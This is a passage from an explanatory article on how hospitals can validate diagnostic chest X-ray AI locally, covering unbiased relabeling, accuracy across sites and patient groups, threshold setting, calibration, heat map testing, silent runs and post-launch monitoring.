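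Elangovan and Ting's main argument against relying on accuracy alone is that unstable explanations undermine doctors' trust even when the diagnoses are right. But more trust isn't always better. In the 2024 *Radiology* study, physicians who saw a marked image with wrong advice usually got the diagnosis wrong. A heat map that increases doctors' trust could make them less likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

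Another argument against separate checks is that local labels are scarce and a hospital should use them to check thresholds and confidence. Chapagai and colleagues' results support this because heat maps added almost nothing beyond confidence, while the NIH threshold for edema failed at Stanford. But a hospital can test explanations by adding noise to an image or covering part of it, which requires no diagnostic labels. It needs experts' outlines only to check plausibility and a study with doctors only to check usefulness.

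How much testing a heat map needs depends on what people do with it. If the hospital turns it off, nobody needs to test it. If doctors see it, someone should test how it affects their decisions, especially when the model is wrong. If a company cites its maps as evidence of safety, it should also show that they are faithful to the model and stay similar when it retrains the model. Even then, the maps would only help show which parts of the image the model used. Testing the model on local patients is a more direct way to find out how often it is right, and every hospital needs to do this whether or not it uses heat maps.

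### Relabeling a sample

A local acceptance test should start with the labels, because every measure of accuracy depends on them. Two radiologists read a sample of recent X-rays independently, without seeing the model's output or the original report, and a third settles their disagreements. This catches errors in the hospital's own records that an AUROC calculated from those records would not reveal.

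Rechecking only the X-rays on which the model and the report disagree can raise the model's score but not lower it. The radiologists may decide that some of the model's apparent errors were correct, but they never look at cases where the model and the report made the same mistake.

A fairer check samples both X-rays that the model flagged and X-rays that it didn't, then weights the results by how common each kind is. Suppose a model flags 600 of 10,000 X-rays for effusion. Radiologists read 200 of the flagged X-rays and find effusions in 120, so about 360 of the 600 flags are correct. They also read 400 of the 9,400 unflagged X-rays and find four effusions, which suggests that the model missed about 94. Its sensitivity is then about 360/454, or 79%. Pooling the readings without weighting them would give 120/124, or 97%.

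The estimate is still imprecise because it depends on those four cases. The 95% interval for the number of missed effusions is about 37 to 239, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 60% and 91%. Reading more unflagged X-rays would narrow this range much more than reading more flagged ones.

### Measuring accuracy by finding and patient group

With reliable labels, the hospital can check whether the company's results hold for its own patients. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) show why this matters. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on the same 191,027 CheXpert X-rays, then measured their AUROC on 202 other CheXpert images and on more than 1,700 images from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system.

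| Test images | Pneumothorax, ResNet-50 | Pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 | Effusion, ResNet-50 | Effusion, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.914 | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.926 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.836 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.853 |

For pneumothorax, the ranking of the two networks reversed on the new patients. A hospital that had chosen the DenseNet-121 for its higher CheXpert score would have ended up with the model that scored lower on those patients.

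The reversal may be due to chance. The two networks' confidence intervals overlap on both datasets, and the ResNet-50's interval on CheXpert runs from 0.809 to 0.989. Zhang and colleagues also chose each network's best epoch using the same 202 images they scored it on, which probably made the CheXpert scores too high. A lead of 0.021 with this much uncertainty is a poor reason to choose one product over another.

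The overall fall in AUROC is clearer, but wrong test labels could have caused some or all of it, because software extracted the MIMIC-CXR labels from radiology reports. By the earlier formula, label errors would explain the ResNet-50's whole drop for effusion if the shares of positive and negative labels that are wrong added up to about 0.18. Relabeling a sample of the images would show how much of the drop came from worse predictions.

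Separate results for each patient group can also reveal a shortcut that the overall AUROC hides. Suppose 1,000 patients have X-rays on a portable machine and 40% of them are diseased, while another 1,000 have X-rays on a fixed machine and 10% are diseased. A model that detects only the type of machine, and gives all portable X-rays one score and all fixed X-rays a lower one, has an overall AUROC of 0.70. Within each group its AUROC is 0.50, because it cannot distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones. A heat map might not expose such a shortcut.

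### Resetting the thresholds

A model can have a good AUROC and still have a badly placed threshold, so the hospital also has to measure sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it will use. It must first decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a missed case. If it wants to catch 90% of effusions and has 50 relabeled ones, it can sort them by the model's score and set the threshold just below the 45th highest.

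The hospital should then check the threshold on different patients, because it will look better on the 50 patients whose scores were used to set it than on others.

Some products don't let hospitals change the threshold. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to explain in the labeling when users can choose a different setting and how they can tell which one is active. If the threshold is fixed and the model misses too many cases, the hospital can either ask the company to change the threshold or stop using the model for that finding.

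### Checking calibration

Calibration matters if doctors see the model's probabilities or the software uses them to sort the worklist, and a threshold test doesn't measure it. The two networks in the study by Zhang and colleagues had almost the same AUROC for effusion on MIMIC-CXR, but their average calibration errors were 0.181 for the ResNet-50 and 0.100 for the DenseNet-121.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw output *z* by a constant T before turning it into a probability:

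p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Zhang and colleagues fitted T on the CheXpert images and got values below 1 (0.746 to 0.820) because both networks were underconfident there. When they used the same values on MIMIC-CXR, the calibration errors barely changed, but the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers rose for both findings. For the ResNet-50 on effusion, it rose from 0.721 to 0.764.

The rise in all four cases follows directly from the formula, although the paper presents it as a systematic effect. When T is below 1, every probability moves away from 0.5. With T = 0.746, for example, the probability for an output of z = 2 goes from 0.88 to 0.94. No probability crosses 0.5, so the model makes the same errors with more confidence. The correction increased this confidence without improving calibration at the second site, so a hospital should fit any correction on its own patients.

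If the only difference between two hospitals is how common the disease is, a simpler correction works:

new odds = old odds × (local odds of disease / training odds of disease)

The odds are p / (1 − p). Suppose 20% of the training patients had the disease but only 5% of local patients do. A stated probability of 50% then becomes about 17%. This assumes that diseased patients look the same at both hospitals, and that healthy patients do too. The relabeled sample can help test this assumption.

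### Testing the heat maps

None of the earlier steps would reveal a meaningless heat map or a switch to another attribution method, so hospitals that show these maps to doctors need to test the maps separately.

A hospital can do two tests without labels if the company allows it to run altered images through the model. It can add faint noise to X-rays and check that each X-ray's attribution map changes much less than maps differ between patients. It can also cover the part of each X-ray where the map is brightest and check whether the model's score falls more than when it covers an equal area elsewhere. Only the company can retrain the model, so the hospital should ask for its results on repeatability across retraining, for the same model version and attribution method it is buying.

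Maps can also suggest where to look for a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues examined Grad-CAM maps of the DenseNet-121's most confident pneumothorax flags on MIMIC-CXR. The map was brightest over the upper right lung in 15 of 18 correct flags and in all eight false alarms. The researchers suggest that the network had learned a location common in CheXpert, perhaps because inserting a catheter on the right side can cause a pneumothorax.

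Their explanation is uncertain because they randomly mirrored the training images, which makes it hard for the network to learn a preference for one side of the picture. The network could still have learned the location relative to the heart. A hospital with the same suspicion could compare the model's sensitivity for left-sided and right-sided cases, which would show whether the pattern matters for patients.

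### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the model processes new images as they arrive, but doctors don't see its output. The run catches failures in the connection between the model and the hospital's systems. Tests on stored images can miss these failures because someone has usually selected and cleaned the files. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, removed side views of the chest before training, which reduced the training set from 223,414 images to 191,027. If a hospital's software sent side views to such a model, the model would score a kind of image it had never trained on.

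This kind of test would also reveal missing images, duplicates and long delays. Mondaq lists it, as "shadow deployment", among the FDA's options for confirming that generative AI works in practice.

The radiologists' reports from the silent run are also valuable because the model has not influenced them. But a silent run cannot show how doctors react to the model's advice, and even a very accurate model may not help if doctors ignore its correct flags or accept its false ones. The hospital therefore also needs a supervised start in which some doctors use the model and others work without it, and it needs to compare the two groups' accuracy on relabeled cases.

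### Monitoring after the launch

A model that passes all these tests can still get worse when the hospital buys a new scanner, treats different patients or changes how it records images. Hospitals can't assume that the company that makes the model will notice. The FDA generally doesn't require companies to submit a monitoring plan for devices that go through 510(k), the route to market for devices similar to one already on sale. It may require one for new types of device or the highest-risk devices.

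The easiest signal to monitor is the share of images that the model flags, because the hospital needs no labels to measure it. If the model normally flags 6% of 2,100 X-rays a week, that is about 126 flags, and with only chance variation, most weeks would fall between 104 and 148. A sudden jump or drop is a reason to look for a cause.

A model can get worse even if the number of scans it flags stays steady. One that used to find 85 effusions a week with 41 false alarms might now find 60 with 66 false alarms, for the same total of 126 flags. The hospital would detect the change only by regularly relabeling scans. The radiologists who relabel them should not see the model's output, because reports written with its help tend to repeat its mistakes. If the hospital used those reports as labels, the model could appear to improve simply because doctors agreed with it more often.

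The hospital should also record which version of the model it is running and ask the company to announce every update, including those its change control plan already covers. A new version requires new tests of accuracy, thresholds and calibration. If only the attribution method has changed, the hospital can keep its earlier test results for the diagnoses but needs to retest the heat maps.
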